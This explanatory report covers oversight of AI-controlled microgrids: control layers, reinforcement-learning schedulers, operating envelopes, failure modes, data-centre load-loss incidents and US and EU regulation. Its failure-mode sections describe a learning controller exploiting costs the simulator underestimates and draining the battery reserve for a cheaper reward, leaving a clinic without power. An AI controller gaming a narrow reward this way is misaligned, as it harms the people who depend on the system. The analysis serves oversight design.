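# Overseeing AI-Controlled Microgrids: Limits, Monitoring, Anomaly Reporting and Human Intervention

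## What is an AI-controlled microgrid, and what does the AI decide?

A microgrid is a group of electrical loads and power sources with clear electrical boundaries that acts as one controllable unit and, in most cases, can connect to or disconnect from the main grid. Hospitals, military bases and remote villages use them, usually with a mix of solar panels, batteries and diesel or gas generators. A switch at the point of connection links the microgrid to the main grid, and a meter there records the power that crosses. When the switch is open, the microgrid is in island mode and has to meet all of its demand from its own equipment. Some microgrids have no main grid within reach and always operate in island mode.

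Software already handles most of a microgrid's operation. An ordinary microgrid controller follows rules written by engineers, such as starting the generator when the battery falls below 30%. An AI-controlled microgrid leaves some of those decisions to a learning controller, a control system whose behaviour comes from data or simulation rather than written rules. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the microgrid, can still override the controller.

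This report uses an invented town as its example throughout. The town has 500 customers, whose demand peaks at 1,000 kW. It owns 1,500 kW of solar panels, a 600 kW diesel generator, and a battery that can deliver 1,000 kW and store 2,000 kWh. A clinic, a water pump and a few other priority loads, which are served first in a shortage, draw 200 kW. A full battery can carry the priority loads for ten hours, or the peak load for two. The diesel generator cannot carry the peak alone, so if the battery is empty on a winter evening in island mode, some customers lose power. On a bright summer noon, the panels can produce 500 kW more than even the peak demand, and an islanded town must store that surplus or waste it.

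*At Last, a Microgrid that Serves Pretty Much Everybody* (Wood, 2026) describes a planned solar and battery microgrid for Pescadero, California, that will connect more than 100 homes and businesses. Wood notes that most community microgrids guarantee power only to critical services such as fire stations and emergency shelters.

### The layers of control

Engineers divide microgrid control into primary, secondary and tertiary layers by speed, and *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (2025) gives the usual timescales for each. Protection sits below these layers and acts faster than all three.

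| Layer | Timescale | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Detect a fault and cut off the faulty part |
| Primary control | Milliseconds to seconds | Keep voltage and frequency stable, share the load among sources |
| Secondary control | Seconds to minutes | Bring voltage and frequency back to their nominal values |
| Tertiary control | Minutes to hours | Schedule batteries and generators, trade with the main grid |

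Protection consists of relays that monitor current and voltage and open a circuit breaker when they detect a short circuit. A fast relay decides within a few cycles of the supply, each lasting about 17 milliseconds at 60 Hz. Danley (2019) explains in *Defining a Microgrid Using IEEE 2030.7* that an islanded microgrid feeds less current into a fault than the main grid would, and that power inside it may flow in either direction. A breaker set for grid-connected mode may then fail to trip as expected, so its settings may have to change with the mode.

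Primary control usually rests on droop, a rule by which each source lowers its frequency slightly as it delivers more power. Lu and Ross (2025), in *An Analogy of Frequency Droop Control for Grid-forming Sources*, write the rule as

f = f_nom − m (P − P_ref)

where f is the actual frequency, f_nom the nominal frequency (60 Hz in North America), P the power that the source delivers, P_ref its power set point, and m the slope. The slope equals the permitted drop in frequency divided by the rated power of the source, so a larger machine has a gentler slope.

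Ganguly, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Droop Control-Based Dispatch of an Islanded Microgrid with Multiple Grid-Forming Sources*, tested two commercial inverters (the devices that connect batteries to an alternating-current network) alongside a diesel generator in island mode. All three had a droop of 0.6%, meaning frequency falls by 0.6% of 60 Hz between no load and full load. At a load of 40% of the combined rating, the formula predicts 60 − 0.006 × 0.4 × 60, or 59.86 Hz. Each machine's measured frequency averaged 59.86 Hz, although it oscillated a good deal around that average.

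Droop lets machines share a load without exchanging messages, because they all settle at the same frequency, so each takes on the same fraction of its rating. Suppose the example town is in island mode with its battery and diesel generator both on 0.6% droop, and a cloud removes 400 kW of solar output. The two sources have a combined rating of 1,600 kW, so each picks up a quarter of its own rating, which is 250 kW for the battery and 150 kW for the generator. The sources pick up this load, and the frequency falls by 0.09 Hz, before any scheduling software detects the drop in solar output.

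Lu and Ross compare the machines to water vessels connected by pipes. The water level represents frequency, and the width of a vessel represents the size of a source. Drawing water from one vessel lowers the level in all of them, and the most water comes from the widest. The main grid is a tank so large that its level never moves. When a valve shuts off that tank, the same draw visibly lowers the level in the remaining vessels, just as a sudden rise in load lowers the frequency of a microgrid in island mode.

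Droop control leaves the frequency slightly off, at 59.86 Hz in the test above. Secondary control removes that error and the corresponding error in voltage, as *Secondary Frequency and Voltage Control of Islanded Microgrids via Distributed Averaging* (2015) describes. Tertiary control sets how much power each source should produce, based on prices, fuel and the state of the battery.

A tertiary decision reaches the machines through the droop rule. To raise the output of one source, the controller shifts its droop line upwards by the slope times the wanted change in power. For a move from 40% to 60% of rated output at 0.6% droop, the shift is 0.072 Hz. Another source shifts down to compensate, so the common frequency does not change. Ganguly and colleagues did this from a laptop that sent new values to all three machines at once. A controller could change the slope instead, but both teams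 warn that this can make the system unstable. In practice, a scheduler acts on a microgrid through a small set of numbers, which other software can check before any machine receives them.

### Dispatch and transition

IEEE 2030.7, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, describes what a microgrid controller must do. It covers only functions above the control of individual components, so it excludes droop control inside an inverter (IEEE, 2018). The standard is still active, and IEEE has authorised a project to revise it.

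It defines two core functions, which Joos, Reilly and colleagues summarised in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2017) while the text was still a draft. The dispatch function computes the set points of generators and batteries and determines which controllable loads are on, in both connected and island mode. The transition function controls the switch between the two modes, including reconnection.

Danley divides the transitions into four cases. In planned islanding, the controller starts generators and balances the load before it opens the switch. Unplanned islanding follows a failure of the main grid, and the controller may have to drop everything except critical loads until more generation comes online. To reconnect, the microgrid must match the main grid's frequency and phase before the switch closes, because a mismatch can seriously damage generators. In a black start, the microgrid has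 lost all power, and the controller starts generation first and then restores loads in order of priority.

Suppose the main grid fails at seven on a winter evening, when the example town is drawing 900 kW and its battery holds 1,000 kWh. The transition function opens the switch and has the battery inverter take over setting voltage and frequency. The dispatch function can then run the diesel generator at its full 600 kW and draw the other 300 kW from the battery, which would keep every house powered for about three hours and twenty minutes. Or it can immediately disconnect 300 kW of ordinary load and save the battery for the clinic in case the generator fails overnight. The better choice depends on how long the outage lasts, which nobody knows at the start, and on how much residents mind losing some power for the evening compared with a risk to the clinic.

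### Where learning enters

*Microgrids R&D Strategic Plan* (Jhala, Arnold and colleagues, March 2026) gives the fullest list of uses for machine learning in microgrids. It is a draft that researchers at US national laboratories wrote for the Department of Energy. The most familiar use is forecasting, in which a model learns how demand and solar output vary with temperature, hour and season, and predicts them from a few hours to a day ahead.

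A less visible task is state estimation. No microgrid has a sensor on every wire, so software infers the missing voltages and power flows from the available measurements. The conventional method fits a physical model to the data by weighted least squares, but Jhala and colleagues note that it can lose accuracy or fail to find an answer when sensors are sparse and loads change fast. A neural network can instead estimate the missing values from patterns in past data. Every later decision relies on the estimate, so errors in it carry over into those decisions.

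Scheduling uses the forecast and the estimate to produce set points. Load shedding is the emergency version of the same task. Jhala and colleagues describe a controller that learns which loads to drop, which generators to adjust and which lines to switch after a major disturbance. Learning can also be used for protection. A learned model might calculate the settings of conventional relays, perhaps adjusting them as conditions change, which leaves a well-understood device to make the final decision within milliseconds. Or the model might replace the relay logic and choose which breakers to open, too quickly for a person to intervene.

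### How reinforcement learning trains a scheduler

Reinforcement learning means training a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. At each step the controller receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action, and gets a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy, the function that maps states to actions, so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely.

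Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids*, offer a case small enough to follow in full. Their state has ten numbers: the charge and temperature of the battery, estimates of current demand and generation, the prices for buying and selling electricity, and four values that encode the time of day and of year. The action is a single number a between 0 and 1, which splits the difference between generation and demand:

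battery power = a × (generation − demand)

The rest goes to or comes from the main grid. If the example town had 1,200 kW of solar output and 700 kW of demand, an action of 0.6 would put 300 kW into the battery and sell 200 kW. In the evening, when demand exceeds generation, the same action would draw 60% of the shortfall from the battery.

The reward is an amount of money made up of three terms. The first is the income or cost from trading with the grid. The second subtracts the cost of battery wear, which is the €3,000 replacement cost multiplied by the share of the battery's usable life consumed in that step. If a battery counts as worn out at 80% of its original capacity, a capacity loss of 0.01 percentage points uses up 1/2,000 of its life and costs €1.50. The third is a penalty for impossible actions, such as charging a full battery. The simulator reduces these actions to what the battery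 can do, and the penalty trains the controller to avoid them.

Salaorni and colleagues trained the policy to make one decision per hour, using Italian prices, temperatures, solar output and household demand. They tested it on a later year and on 28 households that were not in the training data. Its costs were 6.7% lower than with the best fixed rule, which was never to use the battery, and 3.2% lower than with an earlier learning controller. From about June to September, it did no better than either, and at times slightly worse.

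That is a modest gain, and it comes from an easy setting. The microgrid is one household with 3 kW of solar panels. The main grid always covers any shortfall, so the reward has no term for outages or for who goes without power. A scheduler for the example town in island mode would need both terms, and somebody would have to decide how many litres of diesel an hour of power at the clinic is worth, because the controller's decisions would depend on that number.

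The battery in this experiment was simulated, as is the one in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a public set of reinforcement learning test problems that includes a microgrid with the same trading and wear terms. Jhala and colleagues use simulation because many learning algorithms act at random while they explore, and some of those actions would be terrible on a network with customers. After training, the policy can stay fixed, and a small neural network computes an action almost instantly. Some controllers keep learning in service, so the policy they are running may no longer be the one the operator accepted.

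### Advising and acting

The same trained policy can be used in an advisory system, where it shows recommendations on a screen for a person to carry out or decline, or in an acting system, where its output goes straight to the machines. Jhala and colleagues expect operators of acting systems to validate the AI's decisions and override them when necessary. They expect this work to require new skills, including the ability to predict when the AI will go wrong.

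The boundary between advising and controlling is not always clear. A forecasting model nominally only advises, but if an automatic scheduler uses its forecast to set the battery without human review, a bad forecast affects the battery just as a bad command would. An advisory system can also gradually become a controlling one if the operator accepts every recommendation without checking it. For oversight, the useful test is whether a person has the time and information to reject the model's output before it reaches the equipment.

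### How far deployment has gone

AI-controlled microgrids are still at an early stage, according to the Department of Energy. Jhala and colleagues write that many of the AI capabilities vital to microgrids "are not yet commercially mature", and they describe today's AI-driven microgrids as niche demonstrations. Their timetable calls for early prototypes by mid-2027, then pilots and field trials with people in the loop until 2031. The goal for that stage is roughly level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, at which a prototype works in a realistic environment. Larger pilots, codes and standards would follow by 2036.

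The draft also argues for funding, and some of its optimism needs discounting. It claims that AI-driven energy management has cost and resilience advantages over conventional control but cites no trial. Its largest example of validation, a 70 MW data-centre microgrid, is evidence that microgrids can support the main grid, but Jhala and colleagues do not report that a learning controller ran it. The experiments described above leave a similar gap, because Ganguly and colleagues used a formula to set the output of the real machines they measured, and Salaorni and colleagues trained their learning controller on a simulated battery.

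Alaska, which has more than 200 remote microgrids, is home to one current project. In August 2026, Alaska Native News' *UAF leads AI project to strengthen Alaska’s rural power grids* (2026) reported a $725,000 federal award for AURORA-AI, a project led by the University of Alaska Fairbanks. Its partners include Colorado State University, a national laboratory and the electric cooperative of Cordova, a coastal town with its own hydroelectric plant. The team plans to build tools that forecast demand, detect abnormal conditions, optimise energy resources and "support real-time operational decisions". That wording suggests the tools will advise more than control, and they do not exist yet. Because systems that act on their own are not yet common, there is still time to decide how to oversee them, but much of the evidence on oversight comes from simulation and related fields.

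### Why nobody can approve each decision

If the example town installs a learning controller that acts, and the controller recalculates the schedule every five minutes, it will make 288 decisions a day, or about 105,000 a year. Each decision may set the battery, the generator, the solar panels, the exchange with the main grid and several groups of loads.

If a reviewer needed two minutes per decision, reviewing would take 9.6 hours a day. Decisions are also made overnight, so the town would need someone on duty around the clock, which takes about five full-time staff for 500 customers. A regulator supervising 200 such microgrids would have 21 million decisions a year to review. Each review would also use two minutes of a five-minute interval, and the clouds can move in that time.

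A slower schedule would leave fewer decisions to approve. Salaorni and colleagues put the usual interval for this kind of control at 15 minutes to an hour, which gives 24 to 96 decisions a day. The upper figure still means about 35,000 a year, nearly all of them routine. A person who approves thousands of harmless battery settings is unlikely to be alert for the one that leaves the clinic without a reserve. Slowing the scheduler also doesn't slow the faster control layers, and an unplanned switch to island mode happens too quickly for a person to approve it.

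The better proposal is for an operator to approve one plan a day. The operator can read tomorrow's schedule and object to it, which may be enough for a connected microgrid in settled weather. But the controller makes decisions every five minutes because the plan will be wrong by mid-morning. The approval therefore also has to limit departures from the plan by specifying how low the battery's charge may fall, how much power may cross the point of connection, and which loads the controller may never drop. An operator who approves these limits is setting an operating envelope, within which the controller may act freely, rather than approving individual decisions.

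## What can go wrong when a learning system runs a microgrid?

Setting an operating envelope means deciding in advance what to guard against. A learning controller can fail through bugs and broken hardware, like any software, but it can also fail because of how engineers train it. For microgrids, these training-related failures are mostly predictions based on how the methods work, because learning controllers have so far run little real equipment. The best-measured failures come from data centres, where ordinary automation at many sites reacted to the same disturbance in the same way.

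### Conditions unlike the training data

A neural network produces an output for any input, even one far from its training data, and a worthless output looks much like a good one. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) examines proposals for AI in microgrids and warns that networks often fail to detect situations they can't handle. A network can attach an uncertainty estimate to its output, but the paper describes these estimates as unreliable too. High uncertainty may come from noisy data, a poor model or a situation unlike any in the training data, and the estimate doesn't reliably show which.

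Suppose the example town trains its controller on five mild winters and then has a week at −25 °C. The controller's demand estimate might level off near the old peak of 1,000 kW or rise far above it, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the neural network. A written rule may also do badly that week, but an engineer can work out beforehand what the rule will do.

Training on rare extremes helps. Gazos and colleagues also suggest training a forecasting model first on data from similar regions with harsher weather, then fine-tuning it on local data. Both methods widen the range of conditions covered in training, though some weather and faults will still fall outside it.

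### Drift

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy or change in behaviour as real conditions move away from the training data, and it can happen without an extreme event. Suppose 100 of the town's 500 customers replace their oil heating with heat pumps over two years, and each pump adds 2 kW on a cold evening. Demand rises from 900 kW to 1,100 kW, but a forecast based on the old data still predicts 900 kW. In the winter-evening outage described earlier, with the diesel generator at full output, the battery would have to supply 500 kW instead of 300 kW. Its 1,000 kWh would last two hours instead of the three hours and twenty minutes that the controller planned for.

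The equipment also changes as batteries age and households add solar panels. According to Gazos and colleagues, a fault-detection model needs retraining every time a generator joins or leaves the microgrid, because the normal pattern of currents has changed.

Retraining a network on new data can sometimes erase what it learned from the old data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If engineers retrain a controller in September on the summer's data, it could perform worse in January than the version it replaced. The controller's output also does not reliably show when it needs retraining, so detecting drift requires separate monitoring.

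### Physics missing from the simulator

A policy trained in simulation suits the real microgrid only to the extent that the simulator matches it. If the simulated battery delivers 2,000 kWh at any temperature but the real one delivers only 1,500 kWh in a cold snap, the clinic and the other priority loads have seven and a half hours of reserve instead of ten.

Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse, because training favours actions whose costs the simulator underestimates. The underestimate raises the reward just as much as a real saving would. If the simulator includes no cost for starting the diesel generator, the policy may switch it on and off every five minutes, which saves fuel in simulation but wears out the engine in practice. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy.

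### Bad or missing data

Suppose the town is in island mode and drawing 300 kW from the battery when the charge reading freezes at 60%, or 1,200 kWh. Four hours later the battery is empty, but the controller is still scheduling power as if it held 1,200 kWh. The 60% reading does not look wrong on its own. A rule-based controller would make the same mistake, although its engineers could more easily trace which decisions rely on that reading.

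A learned state estimator fills in missing data from past patterns, so its estimates are best when the network is behaving normally and worst during a fault, when sensors are also most likely to drop out. An attacker who feeds the controller false data can cause any of these errors deliberately.

### A reward that leaves something out

A controller can have good data, an accurate simulator and familiar conditions and still do harm, if its reward omits something people care about. Suppose the example town is in island mode on a summer evening with a full battery. The forecast is for a thunderstorm around midnight and sun in the morning. Between eight and midnight the town will use 3,200 kWh. Diesel power costs $0.40 per kWh in fuel, and the reward is the fuel bill with a minus sign in front. Two of the possible plans are:

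| | Cheapest plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from the battery | 2,000 kWh | 800 kWh |
| Energy from the diesel generator | 1,200 kWh | 2,400 kWh |
| Fuel cost | $480 | $960 |
| Left in the battery at midnight | 0 kWh | 1,200 kWh |

The controller picks the cheapest plan because the morning sun will recharge the battery for free. That is the right decision on most nights, but on this one lightning disables the generator at midnight and the whole town loses power, including the clinic. The cautious plan would have cost $480 more, but the operator could then have disconnected the ordinary loads and kept the clinic and the water pump running for six hours, until about sunrise. The reward does not reflect this loss. A blackout burns no diesel, so the hours after midnight score better than any others that night.

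The usual repair is a penalty for every kilowatt-hour that the priority loads go without. If the generator fails at midnight with probability p, the reserve prevents an expected loss of 1,200p kWh. Keeping it costs $480, so it is worth keeping only if

penalty > 480 / (1,200p) = 0.40 / p dollars per kWh

The penalty has to exceed $4 in a storm, when the chance of failure is 10%, and $40 on a calm night, when it is 1%. A penalty of $10 would teach the controller to hold the reserve before a storm and use it on a calm night, which is roughly what the town wants. But this works only if generators fail in the simulator, and fail more often in storms. If the simulated generator never breaks down, p is zero and no penalty is large enough.

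### Tight coupling

The 1,200 kWh in the cautious plan is slack, which is central to the theory of accidents in sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some systems are prone to serious accidents because of their structure, even when each part is well made. Their parts interact in complex ways, so failures spread along unexpected paths and operators cannot immediately understand what is happening. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly follows another in a fixed order, with no buffers except those the designers put in. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to step in, change the order of steps or improvise.

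Power grids were one of Perrow's main examples of tight coupling. A microgrid in island mode is even more tightly coupled because it is small and has fewer buffers against sudden changes.

Gazos and colleagues, a team of three sociologists and two computer scientists, built on this theory. They combined it with research on organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, and with an engineering approach that treats safety as a problem of control. From these they drew five descriptors of a system:

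| Descriptor | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | Linear to complex | How many parts interact, and whether people can follow the interactions |
| Coupling | Tight to loose | How much time, slack and choice people have when something fails |
| Points of control | Centralised to decentralised | Whether one controller decides for the whole system or several decide locally |
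| Dynamics | Low to high | How fast conditions fluctuate, and how often equipment, rules or goals change |
| Adaptive capacity | Low to high | How well the controllers cope with events outside the routine |

Gazos and colleagues claim that AI may loosen the coupling. Perrow associated automation with tight coupling because a conventional automatic system follows a fixed sequence, but they argue that a learning controller can adapt to changing conditions, at least within the limits of its training data. A good forecast of a shortage leaves time to start a generator or choose another response. Fault detection can cut off a damaged part before the fault spreads, and energy management can drop less important loads.

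The claim holds only under some conditions. A forecast gains time only if it is right, and a controller can use up slack as well as create it, as the town's does when it saves $480 by emptying the battery. Whether AI loosens a microgrid's coupling depends largely on whether the controller's reward or limits give slack a value.

### Three functions of a microgrid

Gazos and colleagues applied the five descriptors to three essential microgrid functions. They searched for articles and reviews published between 2015 and July 2022 on using AI for these functions, and discussed the proposals across the two disciplines.

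Forecasting turned out to be the function that most of the others depend on. A more accurate demand forecast helps the scheduler, the operator and any other controller that uses it, but a bad one misleads them all at once, and underestimating demand can cause a general failure. The neural networks that produce the forecasts are also hard to interpret, so an operator who doubts a forecast has little to check it against. Gazos and colleagues see promise in research on forecasts that come with a reliable range. An operator who sees a range of 800 to 1,050 kW for tonight's demand, rather than a single forecast of 900 kW, has a reason to consider paying for more reserve.

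In fault detection, a learned model can classify faults by type and location and pick up anomalies that a conventional model ignores. But it recognises only the kinds of fault in its training data, and larger models take longer to compute. Protection has to act within milliseconds, so a more detailed diagnosis might arrive too late to be useful. The remedy in the literature is to add simple, fast devices near the equipment, which act on their own while the central model updates their settings. This restores the speed, but the extra devices and interactions make the system more complex. This trade-off reportedly limits the practical use of AI for fault detection at present.

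In a shortage, the controller has to favour some users over others, which is a social question as well as a technical one. A model that learns these priorities from past data may keep them after needs change. If the example town's clinic moved to a new building, a controller trained on the old pattern might keep prioritising power to the empty one. Designers also have to choose between one central controller and several local ones. A central controller has data from the whole microgrid, but everything stops if it fails. Local controllers can keep working without a central one if communication between them is reliable.

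The most important finding is that the published proposals for AI in energy management do not cover what happens when forecasting and fault detection use AI too. Gazos and colleagues expect this combination to make the system more complex and more tightly coupled, which qualifies their more hopeful claim. In the example town, a forecast of low demand could lead the scheduler to leave the battery nearly empty. The generator would then run at an unusual level, and a fault detector trained on normal operation might wrongly classify the resulting currents as a short circuit and open a breaker. Each model would have done what its training made likely, so testing any one of them alone could miss the problem.

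This desk study can identify ways a system might fail, but not how often the failures occur or how much damage they do. It did not run a controller or investigate an accident, and most of the work it reviewed consisted of simulations and experiments. It developed the five descriptors while applying them to microgrids, so the microgrid case is not an independent test of them. It also excluded external shocks, so a storm like the one above falls outside its analysis except where it exposes a weakness already in the design. It considered only narrow models trained for one task, and its literature search ended in July 2022. The study is most useful as a list of questions to ask about a proposed design.

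### When many sites react alike

The failures described so far could all, in principle, occur at a single microgrid. Others occur only when many sites act together, and there are measurements of these.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, reviewed the incident in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A lightning arrester had failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. It had not, and the repeated attempts produced six faults in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each fault correctly, the longest in 66 milliseconds, but local voltage fell to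 between 25% and 40% of normal during the faults.

Data centres have batteries to bridge such dips, and many also have a scheme that counts them. Typically, if the scheme detects three dips within a minute, it moves the data centre to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

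A sudden loss of demand leaves too much generation, so frequency rises, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Here, frequency reached 60.047 Hz and voltage rose to 7% above nominal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it, and the grid suffered no serious harm. Apart from the arrester, everything had worked as its designers intended. An inspector at any one data centre would have found a successful switch to backup power. The failure came from the line's reconnection attempts combined with a counting rule that many sites shared.

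A larger event followed two years later, on 22 July 2026, when a conductor came loose on another 230 kV line in Virginia. According to the timeline in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a first group of data centres, drawing 2,970 MW, left the grid within half a minute of the fault, and another 1,099 MW followed about a minute later. PJM, the regional grid operator, attributes this second wave to high voltage caused by the first. Total demand on its system fell by about 3,800 MW in the largest such event it has experienced. Unlike in 2024, when the sites reacted alike to a common disturbance, some of them were also reacting to one another, so they were tightly coupled even though their owners may never have been in contact.

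Similar problems have occurred outside Virginia. Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions* describes cryptocurrency mines in Texas that cut their consumption after faults on transmission lines, when grid operators expected them to stay connected. The chair of PJM's Operating Committee compared the problem to one with wind and solar plants, whose inverters once had similar settings that disconnected them during minor disturbances. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) records numerous losses of computing load since 2022, in both the eastern and the Texas grids, that planning studies had failed to predict.

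### NERC's response

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, only the third in its history. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) sets out seven actions for the companies that plan and run the high-voltage grid. They should:

1. collect detailed models and settings from computing sites,
2. study what happens if many sites drop off together,
3. treat growth, new settings or a new use at a site as grounds for a fresh review,
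4. test a site when it connects,
5. make corrections on the grid side so that routine faults do not cut off computing loads,
6. install recorders that capture how sites behave during a fault,
7. set up direct communication with the sites.

The companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but they are not required to carry out the actions and face no penalty if they don't. The alert also does not bind the data centres, whose equipment triggered the disconnection. Three days earlier NERC had published a voluntary guideline for site owners and equipment manufacturers, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026). It warns that these events can take only seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives the same reason for the alert.

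Binding rules are coming, including a proposed registration category for large computing loads. According to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026), NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the federal energy regulator in November 2026. But in August, Wharton expected it would be 2027 before a reliability standard specified how well a site must ride through a voltage dip.

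### What learning controllers could add

The events in Virginia and Texas involved conventional automation, not learning controllers. They are direct evidence that many independent sites can act in the same way at the same time, and that planners can miss this. Applying these findings to microgrids is a prediction.

A regulator might oversee 200 microgrids like the example town's, all using the same vendor's controller. When the price of electricity drops at midnight, every controller has the same reason to switch its battery from discharging to charging. Each battery can go from delivering 1,000 kW to drawing 1,000 kW, so together they could add 400 MW of demand within one five-minute interval. Each town's records would show a sensible purchase of cheap power. It would take 750 such towns to match the 1,500 MW of July 2024, but far fewer could cause problems on a weak local line.

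A shared software update is another possible cause. Suppose each controller has a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If the 200 sites fail independently, the regulator can expect about two failures a night, and neighbouring crews can help. If the 1% comes from a flaw in an update that every site has installed, the average is still two a night, but all 200 sites fail together on about one night in 100 and none fail on the others. Statistics from any single site would look the same in both cases.

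Learning could reduce this danger if each controller trained on its own town's data and came to behave differently from the rest. For economic reasons, though, a vendor will probably train one model and adapt it to each site, as Gazos and colleagues also recommend for handling extreme weather. The adapted copies may keep the original's weaknesses.

Learning would also make a collective failure harder to explain. After the July 2024 incident, investigators found the cause by talking to data centre owners, who could tell them the rule was to disconnect after three dips in a minute. A planner can put that rule into a model and calculate the effect of the next fault. A neural network that had learned to disconnect under similar conditions would contain no such rule to read. Investigators would have to run the controller on many simulated faults to find out what makes it disconnect, and they would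 need the vendor's permission.

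## Who has authority over these systems, and what does the law require?

A regulator with authority over the vendor could order it to allow those tests. Whether any regulator has that authority depends on where the microgrid is, how large it is and who owns it. Most microgrid law governs electrical equipment or the sale of power, and it applies equally whether a person, a written rule or a learning controller is in charge. The European Union's AI Act regulates the software, but its rules for electricity do not start until December 2027 and will probably not cover most small microgrids.

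### State commissions, utilities and NERC

In the United States, state utility commissions regulate the sale of electricity to homes and businesses. They approve the rates of private utilities, set their service standards, and decide whether a company that runs a microgrid for several customers counts as a utility. In most states they have much less power over utilities owned by a town or cooperative. The example town owns its equipment, so its council, which also employs the operator, would probably supervise the microgrid.

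The local utility has authority over the point of connection. Before a microgrid can connect, its owner must sign an agreement with the utility. This agreement usually requires the equipment to meet IEEE 1547, a technical standard for connecting small power sources. The standard specifies, for example, which voltage dips the equipment must ride through and when it must disconnect. The utility may also cap exports. If the cap were 400 kW and the example town's controller exported 500 kW, the town would be in breach, regardless of what kind of software controlled the exports. But these agreements cover little of what happens inside the microgrid. The utility has no particular reason to check whether an islanded town keeps its clinic supplied, and a remote microgrid has no such agreement because there is no main grid to connect to.

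NERC writes mandatory standards for the bulk-power system, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, define that system as the facilities and control systems needed to run an interconnected transmission network, plus the generation that keeps the network reliable. It excludes local distribution. The standards generally bind only companies on NERC's register, and according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), registration usually depends on the functions a company performs, such as planning transmission or owning generators. A town with a 1 MW peak demand on a distribution line is far too small to need registration. Congress also left Alaska and Hawaii out of this part of the law,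 so Alaska's remote microgrids would be exempt at any size.

### The new category for computing loads

NERC is extending its register to large data centres after the disconnections in Virginia and Texas. On 1 April 2026 it proposed a category called the Computational Load Entity. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) gives the original criteria as a load of at least 20 MW, a connection at 60 kV, and more than 1 MW of computing equipment.

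Those figures are out of date. On 19 August NERC replaced the category with separate ones for owners and operators and raised both thresholds, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the version sent to a final ballot in October applies to loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above. *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reported the same day that it had passed. NERC submitted the rules in November, but they cannot take effect until FERC approves them.

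On 16 July FERC ordered NERC to file standards and registration criteria by 31 December 2026, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. Wilson and colleagues note that FERC left NERC to set the size threshold. They expect registration to expose data centres to FERC's civil penalties, which can reach $1,584,648 per violation per day.

Some data-centre microgrids would fall under these rules. The 70 MW microgrid that Jhala and colleagues describe is large enough, but it would also have to connect at 100 kV or above. A 30 MW campus on a 69 kV line would have qualified under the April proposal but does not under the current one. The criteria depend on size, voltage and type of load, so using a learning controller to run its batteries does not affect whether a data centre is on the register.

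### The EU's test for electricity

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. They must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the design, keep logs, report serious incidents and make human oversight possible. Annex III lists high-risk systems, including those "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of electricity. Whether a microgrid controller qualifies depends mostly on the meaning of "safety component" and "critical infrastructure".

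Legislators amended the first term in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A safety component is still one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The Omnibus added three rules:

1. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to avert or reduce danger to people's health and safety or to property.
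2. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and similar purposes is not a safety component.
3. Despite the second rule, a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The preamble to the Official Journal version of the same law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the old definition risked classifying more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified. It also leaves the provider to determine a system's intended purpose. That alone would let a vendor avoid the duties by describing its product as an optimiser, but the third rule largely prevents this because it depends on the consequences of a failure, not on the vendor's description. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*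 (2026) likewise says that optimisation functions avoid the duties only if their failure poses no health or safety risk. The third rule does not mention property, however, so an optimiser whose failure would only burn out a transformer may still avoid the duties.

The main guide to the second term is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, before the Omnibus became law. On the Commission's reading, an AI system counts only if its user is a critical entity, an organisation designated by a member state under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. Member states can designate electricity suppliers, network operators, producers and storage operators, among others. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that, on this reading, the same AI system falls outside the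 rules when a non-designated operator uses it.

This reading is open to challenge because the Act uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers equipment necessary for an essential service. A court could decide that such equipment is critical even if no government has designated its operator.

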